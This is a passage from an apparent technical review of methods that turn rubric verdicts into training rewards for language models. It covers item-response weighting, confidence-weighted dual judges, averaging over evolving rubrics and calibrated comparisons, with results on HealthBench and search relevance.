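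Two of their other results also suggest that the shared quality is weak. When they split each rubric at random and ranked the answers once with each half, the two rankings correlated at about 0.25 to 0.28 under Rubric Response Theory and 0.12 to 0.27 under rubric points. They also tried to predict which answers would meet a criterion from the verdicts on the other criteria, and the model did no better than a plain average of those verdicts.

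If verdicts on a criterion correlate only weakly with verdicts on the rest of the rubric, the model gives that criterion a low discrimination, however important it is. The reward also ignores the points that the rubric assigns to each criterion. If well-written replies recommended a dangerous dose as often as poor ones, a criterion against dangerous doses would have a discrimination near zero and hardly affect training, even if a doctor had given it the most points. Yazdani and colleagues suggest estimating several qualities for rubrics that involve trade-offs. A simpler precaution would be to keep essential safety criteria out of the model and give them a fixed weight.

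Shen and colleagues make nearly the opposite choice in Recursive Rubric Decomposition, treating agreement between criteria as double counting instead of evidence of quality. Either interpretation can be right, but verdicts can also agree because the judge makes the same mistake on many criteria.

Yazdani and colleagues tested this by deliberately adding errors to the verdicts. They measured how similar the resulting advantages were to the error-free ones, on a scale where 100% means the same direction. The table compares their method with counting the criteria that each answer meets.

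| Planted errors | Change in similarity compared with counting |
|---|---|
| Both directions, on 30% of the criteria | +5.1 points |
| On the criteria with the longest wording | +1.3 points |
| False credit, on all criteria | +0.7 points |
| Both directions, on all criteria | −0.8 points |
| False credit for longer answers | −1.2 points |

The method helps most when a few criteria are unreliable, because it can learn to give them less weight. It does worse than counting when the judge overrates long answers. Verdicts on many criteria then rise together, so the model overestimates the quality of those answers.

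Even in the most favourable case, the method recovered little of the similarity lost to errors. With errors on 30% of the medical criteria, similarity fell from 100% to 49.7% with counting and was 55.7% with the method. These tests also fitted the model to 48 answers per prompt, whereas the version used in training has to predict the parameters from text, so the results may overstate how well that version works.

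### Two judges weighted by confidence

A second judge can reveal errors that a statistical model of one judge's verdicts would miss. In *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026), two models from different companies each read the whole rubric and rate the answer from 1 to 5.

 The method doesn't use only the rating that each judge prints. It reads the probability that the judge assigned to each of the five ratings, then calculates the expected rating and the variance. The weight of a judge's rating is

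confidence = 1 / (1 + variance)

Suppose one judge puts 90% on a rating of 4 and 10% on 5. Its expected rating is 4.1, with a variance of 0.09 and a confidence of 0.92. The other judge splits evenly between 2 and 4, so its expected rating is 3, with a variance of 1 and a confidence of 0.5. The average weighted by confidence is 3.71, compared with 3.55 for a plain average.

If the two expected ratings differ by more than 1.2 points, the method drops the answer by replacing its reward with the average reward of the other answers in the group, which makes its advantage zero.

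Liu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen policy on the medical questions from *Rubrics as Rewards* and tested it on the English part of HealthBench.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 33.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 alone | 33.8 |
| Both, weighted by confidence | 33.0 |
| Both, whole-number ratings, disagreements dropped | 29.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone, disagreements with DeepSeek dropped | 34.2 |
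| Both, weighted by confidence, disagreements dropped | 36.4 |

The full method gained 2.5 points over the better single judge, and it still came first when a model from a third family graded the answers. Weighting by confidence helped only when the team also dropped cases where the judges disagreed. On the science questions in GPQA-Diamond, the gain was 0.6 points and not statistically significant.

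The size of the medical gain is uncertain because small changes in the set-up had large effects. On half of the test questions, lowering the limit for disagreements from 1.2 points to 1.0 reduced the score from 36.5 to 23.5, well below the 33.1 reached when nothing was dropped. The reported confidence intervals for HealthBench account for variation between questions but not between training runs.

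The second judge increased the time spent waiting for rewards from 1.0 to 2.1 seconds per batch because the two judges ran one after the other. Judge calls for a whole training run cost $4.46, including $0.99 for GPT-4o-mini. Using GPT-4o as the only judge cost $18.42 and led to a lower score of 33.5. The method also requires access to the judges' token probabilities, which some commercial models don't provide.

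Confidence is a poor guide to accuracy when a judge is consistently wrong. One rubric required the answer to say that a child's refusal to donate bone marrow should not be overridden. The policy's answer argued that overriding it could be justified, yet GPT-4o-mini gave it an expected rating of 4.99, close enough to the maximum to imply a confidence of at least 0.96. A newer DeepSeek model gave it 1.96, so the method dropped the answer.

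Dropping it avoided a false reward, but the policy also wasn't penalized for the violation. In four further training runs, the method dropped about a quarter of the answers, and GPT-4o-mini had given the higher rating in 99.6% of those cases, so the disagreements came mostly from one judge's leniency rather than from random error. When both judges make the same mistake, as judges from different companies often do, the method has no disagreement to detect. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves such shared biases in place.

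### Averaging over several rubrics

Two judges reading the same rubric will both miss whatever it leaves out. *EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by generating several rubrics for each question and averaging an answer's scores over them. A bad criterion in one rubric then has less influence on the reward.

Here too, correlated errors limit the benefit. With four rubrics, averaging leaves 25% of the error variance if the errors are independent, but 62.5% if their correlation is 0.5. A high correlation seems likely, because one model writes all the rubrics and one judge applies them.

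EvoRubrics also trains the model that writes the rubrics. The policy and the rubric writer are two small sets of trainable weights added to the same base model. At each step, the rubric writer earns rewards for rubrics that spread the answers' scores apart, contain varied criteria, resemble a reference rubric, and help the policy improve its answers when revising.

The team trained on HealthBench and tested on its hard questions. A 4-billion-parameter policy trained with EvoRubrics earned 36.6% of the available points, compared with 27.8% after training on the benchmark's own fixed rubrics and 22.5% before reinforcement learning and fine-tuning. An 8-billion-parameter policy scored 42.3% with EvoRubrics and 38.3% with the fixed rubrics.

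These gains are larger than those of the other methods, but they don't show that averaging reduces noise. The comparison with fixed rubrics changes who writes the criteria, how many rubrics there are and whether they adapt to the policy. A version with an untrained rubric writer also beat the fixed rubrics, though by a smaller margin than the full method did, so adaptation explains only part of the gain. The team ran each experiment once.

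The method takes a lot of compute. With four answers and four rubrics per question, the judge has to score 16 combinations instead of four. Training the rubric writer requires a revised version of each answer for each rubric, and the judge has to score those too.

Rewarding a rubric for spreading scores apart can reward meaningless criteria, which separated answers very well in *RuACT*. The reference rubrics probably limit this risk. Without them, the smaller policy still scored 34.0% on HealthBench's hard questions, but its score on the medical questions from *Rubrics as Rewards* fell from 56.0% before training to 41.7%. Training on the fixed rubrics caused a similar fall, to 42.2%, so the missing references may not be the only cause.

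Ding and colleagues warn that a policy and a rubric writer built on the same model could reinforce each other's biases. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored the answers in both training and testing, so the test could have failed to distinguish real improvements from ones that existed only in that judge's verdicts.

### Comparisons on a common scale

Judges often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to give either one an absolute score. But comparing answers to one question doesn't show whether even the best of them is good. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) combines comparisons with yes-or-no criteria to solve this problem for search engines, but does not train a policy.

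A judge first reads up to ten documents at a time and scores them against each other for a given search query. The method turns these scores into pairwise preferences and fits one score per document, with the same kind of formula that Christiano and colleagues used for clips of behaviour. Scores for different queries are not yet comparable, because each query has its own zero point and spread.

The judge then checks every document against five criteria of increasing strictness, which are the same for all queries. An item response model uses these verdicts to put the scores on a common scale:

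calibrated score = stretch × comparison score + shift

The stretch and the shift are the same for all documents under one query. On one set of queries, the criterion that a document directly answers the question had a difficulty of 0.71. A document with a calibrated score of 0.71 has a 50% chance of meeting that criterion on any query. It also has a 98% chance of being on topic and a 9% chance of treating the topic in depth.

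To test the scale, 46 people graded documents without seeing the scores. Calibration raised the correlation between a query's average score and its average human grade from 0.538 to 0.795. The calibrated scores also ranked a useful document above a less useful one 91% of the time, compared with 65% for the benchmarks' existing labels.

The assumption of one shared quality is much safer here than in Rubric Response Theory. The five criteria are ordered from loosely relevant to thorough, and the average correlation between their verdicts was 0.60, which fell to 0.12 after the model accounted for the calibrated score. Part of the difference is that 150 search results vary far more in relevance than eight answers from one policy vary in quality.

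The method requires two rounds of judging for each set of documents, although a team can reuse the results to evaluate any number of search systems. It also can't correct errors in the comparisons, because the stretch is always positive and calibration therefore never changes the order of documents within a query. If the judge's comparisons favor longer documents, for example, the criteria can't correct the ranking.

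Calibration would also not affect ordinary GRPO, because shifting or stretching a whole group's rewards leaves the advantages unchanged. In a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, stretching the rewards would change the advantages, so groups with larger differences in quality would have more effect on the policy. Schmidt and colleagues' method might therefore help with the eight faultless discharge summaries, but only if the judge can accurately place such similar answers on the scale.
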